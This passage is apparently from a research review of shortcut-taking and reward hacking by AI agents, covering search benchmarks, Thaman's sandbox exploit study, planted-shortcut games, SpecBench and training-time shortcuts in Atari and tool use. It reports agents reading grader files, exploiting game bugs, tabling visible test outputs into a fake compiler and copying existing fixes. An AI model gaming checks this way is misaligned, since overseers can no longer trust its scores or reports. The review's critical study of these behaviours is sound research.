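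### When does the answer first appear?

The score alone doesn't reveal an agent's route, because benchmarks such as *DeepSearchQA* (2026) grade only the submitted answers. Nor can anyone easily calculate Q* on the open web, since that would mean knowing every candidate that fits each subset of clues and every route to the evidence. *FORT-Searcher* instead takes three measurements from the trajectories of successful attempts:

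- the number of retrievals, meaning calls to the search tools
- the round in which the right answer first appears, either in retrieved text or in the agent's own writing
- the share of attempts in which the agent names the right answer before any retrieved text contains it

A long search doesn't always mean the answer was hard to find. On OpenSeeker, a public set of search questions for training agents, successful attempts took 50.2 retrievals on average, but the answer first appeared after an average of only 2.5 rounds. These figures aren't directly comparable because an agent can make several retrievals in one round, but the answer was clearly available long before most agents stopped searching.

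The researchers repeated the measurements with another model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, on 200 questions from each of several sets. FORT is the set they wrote themselves.

| Question set | Retrievals | Round in which answer first appeared | Questions answered correctly | Agent named answer before evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDive | 47.7 | 15.5 | 94.0% | 7.4% |
| DeepResearch-9K | 47.8 | 3.4 | 49.5% | 27.3% |
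| OpenSeeker | 84.7 | 9.3 | 67.5% | 31.9% |
| REDSearcher | 92.1 | 18.7 | 59.5% | 11.8% |
| FORT | 141.0 | 46.9 | 60.5% | 10.7% |

The OpenSeeker figures depend heavily on the model, but the gap between them remains. DeepDive and DeepResearch-9K required almost the same number of retrievals, although the answer appeared much earlier on DeepResearch-9K.

An answer that appears early is not always evidence of a shortcut. It can turn up in a list of search results before the agent has any reason to choose it over the other names there. In the question about the year, the agent treated 1951 as its main candidate after one search but then checked the other conditions, which may be the work the question was supposed to require. Short answers can also appear by accident, since many web pages contain "1951".

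In the table, the answer appeared sooner on DeepResearch-9K than on any other set, but the agent got only about half the questions right. The round of first appearance is averaged over successful attempts, so the agent may have succeeded on the easy half and failed on the rest. Either way, an early average doesn't show that the set as a whole was easy.

The researchers also checked whether answers appeared later when the agent had to follow a more demanding chain of dependent searches. The rank correlation was positive but modest, at 0.31 for the public question sets and 0.36 for FORT. The time of first appearance therefore also depends on other things and is not a good substitute for Q*.

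Their measure of prior knowledge is better supported. Three annotators read 200 trajectories without knowing how the automatic measure had classified them. In 89% of the trajectories the measure had flagged, they agreed that the agent had named the answer before finding evidence. They found the same behaviour in only 3% of the others. However, an agent that names an answer early may still test it properly. The measure would also miss an agent that relies on memory without writing the answer down.

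### Writing questions that resist the cheap route

FORT's method has a control for each of the four risks. To limit the use of prior knowledge, it starts from obscure subjects, preferably ones without an English Wikipedia page. To keep clues off the same page, it draws facts from different sources and derives new ones from them, such as the age difference between a person and their adviser. To avoid overly selective clues, it chooses ordinary facts over famous ones. For Marie Curie, it would use her work at a university in France rather than her Nobel Prizes in two sciences.

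The method also leaves out the names of intermediate people and places, and replaces exact values with vaguer but true descriptions. The year 1863 might become "the second half of the nineteenth century". A strong search agent then tries to answer each draft question. If the agent succeeds in fewer than about 30 retrievals, the method revises the clues once.

To see which controls mattered, the researchers removed three of them one at a time and ran an agent on 3,000 questions for each version. Making values vague had the largest effect. Without it, the agent answered 78.8% of questions correctly instead of 64.2%, and the answer first appeared in round 9.3 instead of 16.1. When well-known subjects were allowed, the agent named the answer before the evidence in 15.3% of attempts, up from 12.7%.

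Vague clues can also allow a second correct answer. In a manual audit of drafts the agent had failed to solve, the share with a unique answer rose from 72% before revision to 90% after. For drafts the agent had solved too quickly, revision made the clues vaguer and the share fell from 96% to 92%. Each figure comes from only 50 questions, so the fall amounts to two questions.

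## Do shortcuts become more common as tasks get longer and harder?

A shortcut should become more attractive when the intended route gets longer and the shortcut doesn't. Testing this on agents means making a task longer or harder, leaving its shortcuts unchanged, and counting how often agents use them. Two studies come close to this. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) logged everything agents did on data and programming jobs and counted the exploits. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents write whole programs and compared the results on tests the agents could see with those on hidden tests.

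### Four jobs of six steps

Thaman's agents work in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer with no network connection, where they can run commands and read and write files. The tasks form four families, each a job with six steps:

- Data pipeline: the agent cleans raw event logs, checks them against a set of rules, extracts features, trains a model, evaluates it on hidden data and tests it on corrupted data.
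- Log forensics: it finds an anomaly in a service log, extracts the IDs of the affected requests, matches them to records in other files, identifies the cause, writes a script to fix it and tests the script on replayed logs.
- Performance optimisation: it times a program, finds the slow part, speeds it up, checks that it still handles hostile inputs, runs it with limited memory and reports the new timings.
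- Multi-file reconstruction: it finds missing records, rebuilds a dataset from fragments, checks it for consistency, writes patches, tests the process on corrupted versions and writes an audit report.

An agent can get each step as a separate task or work through a chain in which each step needs the previous step's output. A grader outside the sandbox recomputes the correct results and compares them with the agent's.

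Thaman reports adding no deliberate loopholes, but the files are laid out as in many public benchmarks, with grading scripts and leftover data where the agent can read them. One step in log forensics requires the agent to find certain request IDs in a 50 MB log, which takes about eight tool calls to do properly. An agent running o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, listed the folder, found an index file belonging to the grader, and copied the IDs from it in two calls. The IDs were right, so the attempt counted as a success. A second program, which reads the log of the agent's actions, also recorded the attempt as an exploit.

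That second program looks for six kinds of exploit: reading leaked answers, tampering with the code that measures the agent's work, forging a file to skip a step, exploiting a weak format check, writing code that works only for the visible tests, and disrupting the evaluation so that a failure doesn't count. An attempt counts towards the exploit rate if it contains at least one.

To check the program, Thaman read 50 attempts it had flagged and 50 it had not. Three of the flagged attempts were false alarms, and none of the others contained an exploit. But a sample of 50 is too small to rule out exploits in up to about 6% of unflagged attempts, which is higher than the exploit rates of most of the models.

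Thaman tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, none newer than November 2025. The table shows how often they got a step right, and their exploit rates on the standard and hard versions of the steps.

| Model | Correct results | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
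| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

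### The jump at five

Thaman ran chains of one to seven tasks. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two, rose moderately up to four, jumped to an average of 8.1% at five, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

Thaman attributes the jump to hidden grading at step five, though the jump could also suggest that longer tasks lead to more shortcuts. During the first four steps, an agent can check its own work, for example by counting records or confirming that a file has the right format. Step five is the first where the grader uses hidden data or measurements, so the agent can't tell whether it has succeeded. If Thaman is right, length has little effect, and a chain of two tasks should produce the same jump when the second has a hidden check.

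This explanation doesn't fit all four families. In performance optimisation, hidden tests already grade the third step and another hidden set grades the fourth, so the jump should come at length three. Yet Thaman describes the jump at five as consistent across all the families. The attempts at separate steps could help to test the explanation. If it is right, steps five and six should have higher exploit rates even outside a chain, but Thaman reports those rates only by family.

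The jump may also be partly chance. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, so a single model's rate can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. The 13 models together attempted 65 chains of length five, so the 8.1% rate represents about five chains. If two or three chains of length four contained an exploit, the difference would mean very little.

Longer chains would also have higher rates simply because each extra step is another opportunity for an exploit. If each step in a chain of five independently carried the same risk as in the table's standard column, about 19% of the chains would contain an exploit, averaged over the models. The reported 8.1% is less than half of that, so on these numbers agents were less likely to exploit any given step when it was part of a chain. The checks between steps, which reject most forged files, may have made shortcuts harder to use, or a few attempts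 may have contained several exploits each while most contained none. Either way, the chains are poor evidence that length itself makes agents more inclined to take shortcuts.

### The same steps, made harder

The comparison between standard and hard steps is more informative. A hard step has 2 to 10 times as much data, more decoy files, tighter limits on time and memory, more hostile inputs, stricter format rules and more hidden checks. Agents that completed a step honestly needed a median of 12 tool calls for the standard version and 23 for the hard one. Thaman says the available exploits stayed the same.

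The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, and the average doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%. If each model's rate had been equally likely to rise or fall, all 13 would have risen about once in 8,000 experiments. But the models all faced the same steps, so any quirk of the hard versions could have raised every rate at once.

The decoys might be such a quirk. Thaman's rules for a more secure version of the sandbox list decoys, along with cached answers and grading files, as information that agents shouldn't be able to find. If opening a decoy can count as an exploit, an agent that explores its folder no more than before will be flagged more often when the folder contains more decoys. Breaking down the increase by type would help test this, since a rise in leaked information alone, without more forged files or tampering, would point to the decoys.

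The tighter limits are another problem. An agent that is running out of time on a long job may take a shortcut that it would have ignored with another ten minutes. The intended route still takes too long in that case, but because of the deadline rather than the complexity of the work. An experiment that changed only the amount of data, or only the deadline, could separate the two effects.

Claude Opus 4.5's shortcut rate rose from 0% to 1.2%, which is only about three attempts out of 240 if the hard versions had as many attempts as the standard ones. Thaman acknowledges that the increases for models near zero aren't statistically significant individually, and bases the claim on the pattern across all 13 models. So the data don't establish that any one of the models near zero starts to take shortcuts when tasks get hard.

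### Rates the sample could not produce

Some of the published rates don't match the described experiment. Each model attempted ten six-step instances of each family, which makes 60 observations per family. The lowest possible exploit rate above zero is therefore one in 60, or 1.7%. But Thaman reports a rate of 0.4% for DeepSeek-V3 on the data pipeline, which would need at least 223 observations.

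The larger rates don't fit either. None of the paper's 44 family rates above zero matches a whole number of exploits out of 60, even after rounding. DeepSeek-V3's overall rate of 0.6% doesn't match a whole number out of 240 observations, since one exploit would be 0.4% and two would be 0.8%.

The explanation may be innocent, such as extra attempts that the paper doesn't describe or some weighting of the results. But the confidence intervals and significance tests presumably depend on the same counts. The paper also describes its examples of agents' reasoning as verbatim in the main text but as "synthetic reconstructions" in the appendix. Thaman promises to release the agents' logs. Until someone recomputes the rates from them, the large differences deserve only moderate confidence and the small ones almost none.

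### Games with planted shortcuts

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had more control over the shortcuts because they planted them. In their main test of difficulty, five models played three single-player games. Each model could also browse files that included the game's solution and its source code, which contained a bug. A program recorded a hack whenever the model read the solution or exploited the bug.

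Each game had five levels of difficulty. Wordle, a word-guessing game, allowed six guesses at the easiest level and two at the hardest. A sliding-tile puzzle was scrambled with 5 to 50 random moves, and Tower of Hanoi had three to seven disks.

Tower of Hanoi shows clearly how a fixed shortcut can become more valuable. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes

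2^n − 1 moves

The bug lets the player break the rule about larger disks. Every disk except the largest then needs only two moves, one out of the way and one to its final place, so the puzzle takes

2n − 1 moves

With three disks, the bug shortens the solution from 7 moves to 5. With seven disks, the same bug shortens it from 127 moves to 13, saving 114 moves instead of 2.

The hack rate rose steadily with difficulty for most of the models and games. In one Wordle game with only two guesses, a model read the source code and noticed that the game completed short guesses with letters from the secret word. It called this "a cheat mechanism", planned to use it, and then also opened the file containing the answer.

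Roth and colleagues also made the shortcut harder while keeping the game the same. The solution file was easiest to reach when the instructions gave its location, and hardest when it was encrypted and buried among other files. The hack rate fell as the file became harder to reach. Two models opened it every time when they were told where it was, and never at any other level of difficulty. These results support the idea that the hack rate depends on the difficulty of both the game and the shortcut more directly than Thaman's do, because Roth and colleagues changed one difficulty at a time.

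But each combination of model, game and level was played only ten times, so one result could move a rate by 10 percentage points. Wordle with fewer guesses is also harder without being more complex, because it has fewer steps and no additional parts. And the instructions didn't forbid reading other files. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity, although some agents described what they were doing as cheating.

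In another of their experiments, which involves length more directly, three models each played series of ten Wordle games while remembering the earlier ones. The models often needed several games to discover the solution file, but once a model had used the file, it almost always did so again. A long session therefore gave an agent more time to find a shortcut and more chances to repeat it, even though the games didn't get harder.

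Larger tasks don't always make shortcuts more common. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and had judges decide whether each final submission was a reward hack. They classified 70.7% of submissions as hacks when the dataset had 100 rows, 52.7% when it had 10,000 and 47.9% when it had 100,000. One possible reason is that more rows make it easier to train a good model honestly while adding little work, since the agent can run much the same code on them. This result also makes Thaman's hard steps harder to interpret, because a larger dataset was supposed to make honest work less attractive there.

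### Features tested separately, then together

In the experiments above, a program or a judge decided whether the agent had done something it shouldn't. SpecBench instead evaluates the finished work. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent writes a complete program from a specification. The reference versions range from about 1,500 lines of code for a JSON data parser to about 110,000 for an operating-system kernel.

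Each task has two sets of tests. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the agent can run them as often as it likes while it works. The held-out tests combine the same features in the way that a real user might. Zhao and colleagues say the held-out tests require nothing that isn't already in the specification, and the reference program for each task passes both sets. They measure the difference between the two pass rates:

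Δ = s_visible − s_held-out

If a program passes all the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones, its gap is 40 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues ran about 2,000 attempts using three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenCode, an open-source tool that they ran with several other models. A search program repeatedly asked the agent to improve its code. Almost all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but their held-out test results varied widely.

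The average gap rose with the size of the reference version, and so did the 90th percentile, which only one attempt in ten exceeds. The 90th percentile rose by about 27 points (28 in the paper's abstract) for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000 lines. A 100-point gap means that a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one.

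The argument from complexity predicts this pattern when the check doesn't grow with the task. The smallest programs averaged 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, or about one test per 100 lines, while the largest averaged 45,600 lines and 54 visible tests, or about one per 840. Zhao and colleagues also attribute the larger gaps to interactions outgrowing the tests.

Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, though (R² = 0.21). Zhao and colleagues point out that some small programs have difficult interactions and some large ones divide neatly into modules. Size is also correlated with programming language. Seven of the nine smallest programs are in Python, while the largest are all in C except for one in Go. C programs have to manage their own memory, and bugs in such programs often appear only when several features run together. Each round of work was also limited to ten minutes,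 or twenty for compilers, so an agent writing a kernel got no more time per round than one writing a JSON parser.

### A compiler that was a list of answers

The clearest shortcut in SpecBench came from a task to write a compiler, a program that translates code in the language C into instructions a computer can run. Codex ran the programs in the visible tests through GCC, an existing compiler, and recorded their output in a 2,900-line table. The supposed compiler computes a short fingerprint of any program it receives, looks the fingerprint up in the table and produces code that prints the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

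Earlier in the same attempt, Codex had also written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. But the search program, AIDE, develops several versions and favors the one with the highest visible score, so it chose Codex's table over the compiler.

*SpecBench* compares three search methods, including AIDE, a product of Weco AI. All four *SpecBench* authors work at Weco AI, and three of them also wrote the paper that introduced AIDE, so they have an interest in the outcome. However, the results don't particularly favour AIDE. It gave Codex its best held-out scores but gave OpenCode its largest gap, and it selected the lookup table, which reflects poorly on it as a search method.

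A task to build a SQL database shows a more common problem. SQL is a language for querying tables of data. JOIN combines two tables, GROUP BY sorts the rows into groups, and HAVING keeps only the groups that meet a condition. Agents often wrote separate code for each of these, and each piece passed its own visible test. But when a query joined a table of employees to a table of departments and then grouped the rows by department, the grouping code couldn't find the department column, because it didn't handle columns that came from the join.

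One such database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. That gap is large, but the task has only 11 held-out tests, so a single test could change it by about 9 points. The nearest possible result to 35% is four passes, or 36%.

### Did the agent cheat, or could it not do the work?

Zhao and colleagues call the gap a measure of reward hacking, but an agent can also fail the combined tests simply because they are harder. Suppose an agent makes an honest attempt, and each feature works 95% of the time a test uses it. A visible test with one feature passes 95% of the time. A held-out test that needs four features, each failing independently, passes 0.95^4 of the time, or about 81%. The gap is 14 points even though the agent took no shortcut, and it would grow if the tests for larger programs combined more features.

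*SpecBench* contains some evidence for this objection. Zhao and colleagues read a sample of the programs and found few deliberate exploits. Most failures came from features that didn't work together or from unusual cases that the agent missed. They write that the SQL database was not a case of deliberate reward hacking.

SpecBench also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. Its developers had never used SpecBench's tests, so nobody could have tailored it to the visible ones. Even so, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests but only 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. In nearly all the failures, the compiler accepted an invalid program instead of reporting an error.

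Zhao and colleagues treat this as reward hacking too, because the developers had relied on a different set of tests that contained only valid programs. That stretches the term a long way, since a team that overlooks a requirement its tests don't cover has made an ordinary mistake. The comparison may also understate the gap that honest work produces, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the set the developers had used. For the agents that AIDE directed on the same task, the median gap was 55 points, so honest mistakes of this kind probably don't explain the whole gap.

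Writing separate code for each SQL feature is a shortcut if the agent could have built a database that worked as a whole but stopped because the visible tests passed. It is an honest error if the agent tried to build one and failed. The gap is the same in both cases. When agents could also see some combined tests, the gap on the SQL task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that they had been able to build a working database but hadn't done so. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points with more tests, which looks more like inability.

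The gap can also be small when an agent hasn't solved the task. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, and so does a fake that works everywhere. If an agent's compiler secretly passed each program to GCC, and GCC was available during grading, it would do well on both sets of tests even though the agent had avoided the task completely.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting reward hacking on shorter programming problems. A language model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and held-out tests added very little. This is another reason to be cautious about calling every failed held-out test a hack.

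SpecBench is more convincing as evidence that the score misleads. Someone who sees a program pass all its visible tests will overestimate it, and probably by more if the program is large. This is true whether the agent cheated, did the minimum or reached the limit of its ability. But this increase with size doesn't show that agents choose shortcuts more often on larger tasks.

### Longer searches

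Giving agents more time didn't reliably close the gap. Zhao and colleagues measured the gap after each round of improvement, and it never disappeared. The worst gaps often grew as the search continued, because a change that fixes one visible test doesn't necessarily improve the underlying design.

Their appendix contains an earlier version of the work with clearer figures. Agents made 100 rounds of changes to algorithms for problems such as scheduling and to GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic in machine learning. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran by itself, while a hidden test measured whether it sped up the training of a whole model.

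After ten rounds on the kernels, the share of tasks with a better visible result was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a better hidden one. After 100 rounds, the gap was 57.8 points. The easy real improvements seem to come early, and later rounds seem to produce more changes that improve only the visible result.

Zhao and colleagues count every kernel that shows an improvement only when tested by itself as a reward hack. This definition is too broad. If a kernel accounts for 1% of training time, making it twice as fast saves half a percent overall, which normal variation between runs could easily hide. The kernel would still be a real improvement, and the agent would have done exactly what the visible test required.

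### Are stronger models better or worse?

The two main studies seem to disagree about stronger models. In SpecBench, models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, had smaller gaps. Their visible scores were about the same as those of weaker models, so the smaller gaps came almost entirely from higher held-out scores. MMLU is a crude measure of programming ability, though, and the strongest models still had gaps. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points with all three search methods.

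Thaman's results show almost no relationship between how strong a model is and how often it takes shortcuts. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between correct results and exploit rate is about 0.06. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 produced the most correct results, and their exploit rates on standard steps were 0% and 11.8%. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger ones tended to exploit more, from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3. Thaman links this to how much reinforcement learning the models had received, rather than to strength itself.

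Both findings can be true because the studies measure different things. A model that is better at programming will write databases whose parts work together, so its gap will shrink. The same model may also be better at noticing an index file full of answers. Thaman counts copying from that file as an exploit even though the answer is correct, whereas SpecBench would register a problem only if the finished program failed a test.

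Stronger models may therefore produce fewer broken programs and more successful exploits. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an article from the coding-software company Cursor, Jain reports that for 63% of the bugs Claude Opus 4.8 fixed on the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, the agent had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. A fix that the project's own developers wrote will usually work, so it would also pass held-out tests.

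## Do agents learn shortcuts during training?

The agents in Thaman's sandbox found their shortcuts during the test. A shortcut that an agent learned in training is harder to spot because the trajectory contains no leaked file or forged result. The agent scores well until the pattern it relies on changes.

### Watching the wrong paddle

In the Atari game Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents trained on Pong relied on the position of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's. The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, so their heights are more than 99% correlated. The ball also flickers, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide.

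Experimenters found a shortcut in Pong by building agents whose decisions people can read as a series of tests on named objects. These tests compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. When the experimenters made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, both the readable agents and ordinary neural networks did about as badly as random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influence a network's decision, had not revealed this shortcut because they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

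Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the readable agents' input. The resulting agents could play whether the opponent was visible or hidden, so the intended strategy had been learnable.

In another game, Kangaroo, the scoring itself rewards the wrong behavior. The player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Agents learned to punch monkeys and got fairly high scores without completing the level. An agent that understood the game perfectly might do the same if its only goal were points. In Pong, the score rewards the right behavior, and the weakness is in how the agent earns its points.

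### Why make a game easier?

An agent that fails on a harder version of its training task may have learned a shortcut, or the new version may be too hard. If the agent fails on an easier version, difficulty can't be the explanation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to test agents on HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games. The first release had 50 variations on 16 games (*HackAtari*, 2024), and the collection has since grown to more than 220 variations on over 30 games.

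The games' source code isn't public, so HackAtari changes values in the game's memory as it runs. In one version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stays still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. This only hurts players who follow the paddle instead of the ball, because they get no useful information just when they have to make a return. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one variation stops all the cars.

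Blüml and colleagues tested several kinds of agent on 17 games, with one to four variations of each. They scaled the scores so that random play was zero and an expert human was one. Every kind of agent did significantly worse on the variations overall. The readable agents from the Pong study, which receive a list of objects instead of raw pixels, had the smallest drop, at 20%. IMPALA, an agent with a more complex network than most of the others, still scored above the human expert on average. A drop can therefore be evidence of a shortcut even when the agent still plays well.

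For comparison, 128 people each played one of 15 games. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes to get a score, and then played a variation for 15 minutes. People maintained their performance on many of the variations. The comparison favours people somewhat, because they always played the variation last and could learn as they went, whereas the agents got no training on it. But the agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original, which is more than five weeks of continuous play at the normal 60 frames a second.

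The size of a performance drop on an easier version doesn't by itself show which pattern the agent relied on. A network trained only on moving traffic has never seen a road full of stationary cars, and it may fail because the picture is unfamiliar. In Pong, the correlation and the successful repair together identify the shortcut.

### Labels that trigger a web search

Language-model agents can learn similar shortcuts when they choose tools. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 factual questions, for which a web search helps, and 500 maths questions, for which running Python code helps. The model earned reward only for correct final answers.

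In each training run, the researchers added one cue to every question of one type. For the factual questions, the cue was a source label that mentioned a web index, a tag that read "REFERENCE", or an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of these indicated whether the question needed a search.

They then gave the model maths questions with and without the cue. If T is the search tool, x the question and a the cue, the strength of the shortcut is

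Δ = P(T | x with a) − P(T | x without a)

The web-index label had the largest effect. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the trained model searched the web in 40.1% of cases with the label and 0.9% without it. On harder maths problems, the label raised the search rate by 19.9 percentage points. When the training questions had no cue, adding the label at test time changed the search rate by less than 2 points.

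The unnecessary searches barely affected the answers to the school problems. The model got 83.0% right with the label and 84.4% without it, so a benchmark that grades only final answers would hardly reveal the problem. The answer-tag instruction did more harm, lowering accuracy from 93.4% to 81.6%.

### How reliable does the cue have to be?

Yang and colleagues also varied how often the answer-tag instruction appeared with factual questions rather than maths questions during training. The table shows the resulting increase in searches on maths questions, in percentage points.

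| Share of cued training questions that were factual | Harder maths | School maths |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The shortcut was clear at 80% and gone at 70%, which looks like a threshold. Each row comes from a single training run with a single cue, so another run might show a different threshold or a gradual decline.

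The opposite experiment produced almost no shortcut. When cues that suggested programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, appeared with the maths questions during training, adding them to factual questions did little to make the model run Python. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent learns to associate a cue with a tool only if it has learned to use that tool well. Training raised the model's accuracy on factual questions from about 25% to 55%, but it didn't improve the model's maths.

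Swapping the cues tested whether their meaning mattered too. Programming cues on factual questions increased searches on maths questions by at most 3.5 points. Search cues on maths questions increased the use of Python on factual questions by at most 2.2 points. Competence therefore seems to make the shortcut possible, and a cue whose meaning fits the tool makes it much stronger.

Another possible explanation is that the agent associates the cue with whichever tool earns more reward, regardless of how well it can use that tool. Searching helped the model earn more reward, whereas running Python may have made little difference to its maths score. Training an agent that already programs well on problems where Python doesn't help would separate the effect of reward from that of skill. It is also unclear whether the cue's meaning matters, because the answer-tag instruction has no obvious connection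 with searching. That instruction also came at the end of the question, while all the programming cues came at the beginning.

### Paying only for necessary tools

Yang and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut by penalising each unnecessary tool call:

reward = r − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls)

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so two unnecessary calls cancel the reward for a correct answer. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, classified each call as necessary or unnecessary. With this penalty, the trained model searched on no more than 0.3% of maths questions, with or without the cue. In most comparisons, its maths accuracy was about the same as or higher than after training that used no cue.

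The published results for this penalty cover only maths questions, where the right number of searches is nearly always zero. An agent that stopped searching altogether would do just as well on this measure. Results on the factual questions would show whether the agent had learned when to search.

The judge also had to decide whether a competent model could answer without the tool, which depends on the model. A large model may remember a fact that a small one has to look up. If the judge wrongly calls that search unnecessary, the penalty discourages the small model from using the tool as intended. GPT-5 Nano also judged whether the final answers were correct, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it may introduce its own biases.

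The cues were also artificial. In the main experiments, a cue appeared in every question of one type and none of the other, a cleaner pattern than most real training data would contain. The results come from one model trained on 1,000 questions, with one run for each condition. They show that this kind of shortcut can form, but not how common it is in the agents that companies release.

### A hundred steps in seven rounds

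A trained network can also skip steps without relying on a misleading cue. Suppose a light is off, and each of 100 instructions is either to flip the switch or to leave it alone. Following the instructions in order will show whether the light ends up on, but so will counting the flips and checking whether the total is odd.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied this kind of saving in transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, each of which processes the whole sequence at once. The tasks they studied have a finite number of states, and each input σ_t changes the state q according to a fixed rule δ:

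q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than T, the number of inputs in the sequence. They prove that such a shortcut always exists with a number of layers at most proportional to log T.

The proof treats each input as a table that lists the next state for every possible current state. Two neighbouring tables combine into one, just as two flips of a switch combine into no change. The network can combine all the neighbouring pairs at once, so 100 tables become 50, then 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally 1. That takes seven rounds instead of 100 steps, and the final table gives the exact result for any starting state.

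Many tasks break down into counters that wrap around, like a clock, and memory cells that keep a value until something resets it. For these tasks, a fixed number of layers is enough for sequences of any length. For other tasks, no solution with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable size exists unless two classes of computation that computer scientists believe to be different turn out to be the same.

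Liu and colleagues then trained small transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 tasks of this kind, with sequences of 100 inputs. For every task, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99% of states right on new sequences. The networks couldn't have memorised the answers, because they were trained on at most a million of at least 2^100 possible sequences.

### When the shortcut breaks

The networks did worse when the mix of inputs changed. In the light-switch task, half of the training instructions were flips, so a sequence of 100 nearly always had between 35 and 65 of them. Accuracy fell as the share of flips moved away from half. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network counts the flips but can tell whether the total is odd or even only if it saw that total in training.

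Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. This is consistent with the proof, which shows that a suitable network exists for each length, not that a network trained on one length will work on another. A recurrent network, which updates its state one input at a time, stayed perfectly accurate in both tests.

The transformers did as well as the recurrent network when they wrote down each state before working out the next and attended more to recent text. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) explains that writing down the states makes the task easier because a single layer can look up the current state and the next input, then apply the rule. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) also found that transformers that write out their steps can track states over sequences of arbitrary length.

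It is still hard to predict which tasks a network will handle on inputs longer than those it was trained on. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) describes two pattern-recognition tasks with very similar structures, but transformers perform far better on longer inputs in one task than in the other. Earlier theories about what transformers can compute don't explain the difference.

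Liu and colleagues call these solutions shortcuts because they need fewer sequential steps of computation, but they aren't necessarily shortcuts in the benchmark sense. A network that combines the tables correctly can track states, just as a person who counts the flips has solved the light-switch problem. If the network has learned only the common totals, however, it can pass a test with ordinary sequences and fail on unusual ones, so its solution is also a benchmark shortcut.

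The proof also assumes that the whole list of inputs is available at the start. An agent that has to search a database before deciding what to do next doesn't have that list. It may work out its next move in fewer internal steps, but it can't combine results it hasn't yet received.

### Does complexity matter in training?

In Liu and colleagues' result, the shortcut saves more steps on longer tasks. Combining tables in pairs takes seven rounds for 100 inputs and ten for 1,000, while following the inputs one at a time takes 100 and 1,000 steps. Other kinds of complexity make the shortcut harder to learn. In their experiments, transformers needed more layers for complex tasks in which the order of the inputs affected the result.

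Neither HackAtari nor *Spurious Tool Use* tests whether more complex tasks teach agents more shortcuts. Agents learned a shortcut even in Pong, one of the simplest Atari games, so a task doesn't have to be complex to teach one. A direct test would train the same model on tasks of two, five and ten steps, with a cue that predicts the right action equally often in each, and then break the link between the cue and the action. If complexity encourages shortcuts, the agent should rely on the cue more as tasks get longer. But if Yang and colleagues are right about competence, reliance could fall on the longest tasks, because a cue can't trigger the use of a tool the agent never learned to use.

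## Can questions about other people's beliefs be answered without reasoning about them?

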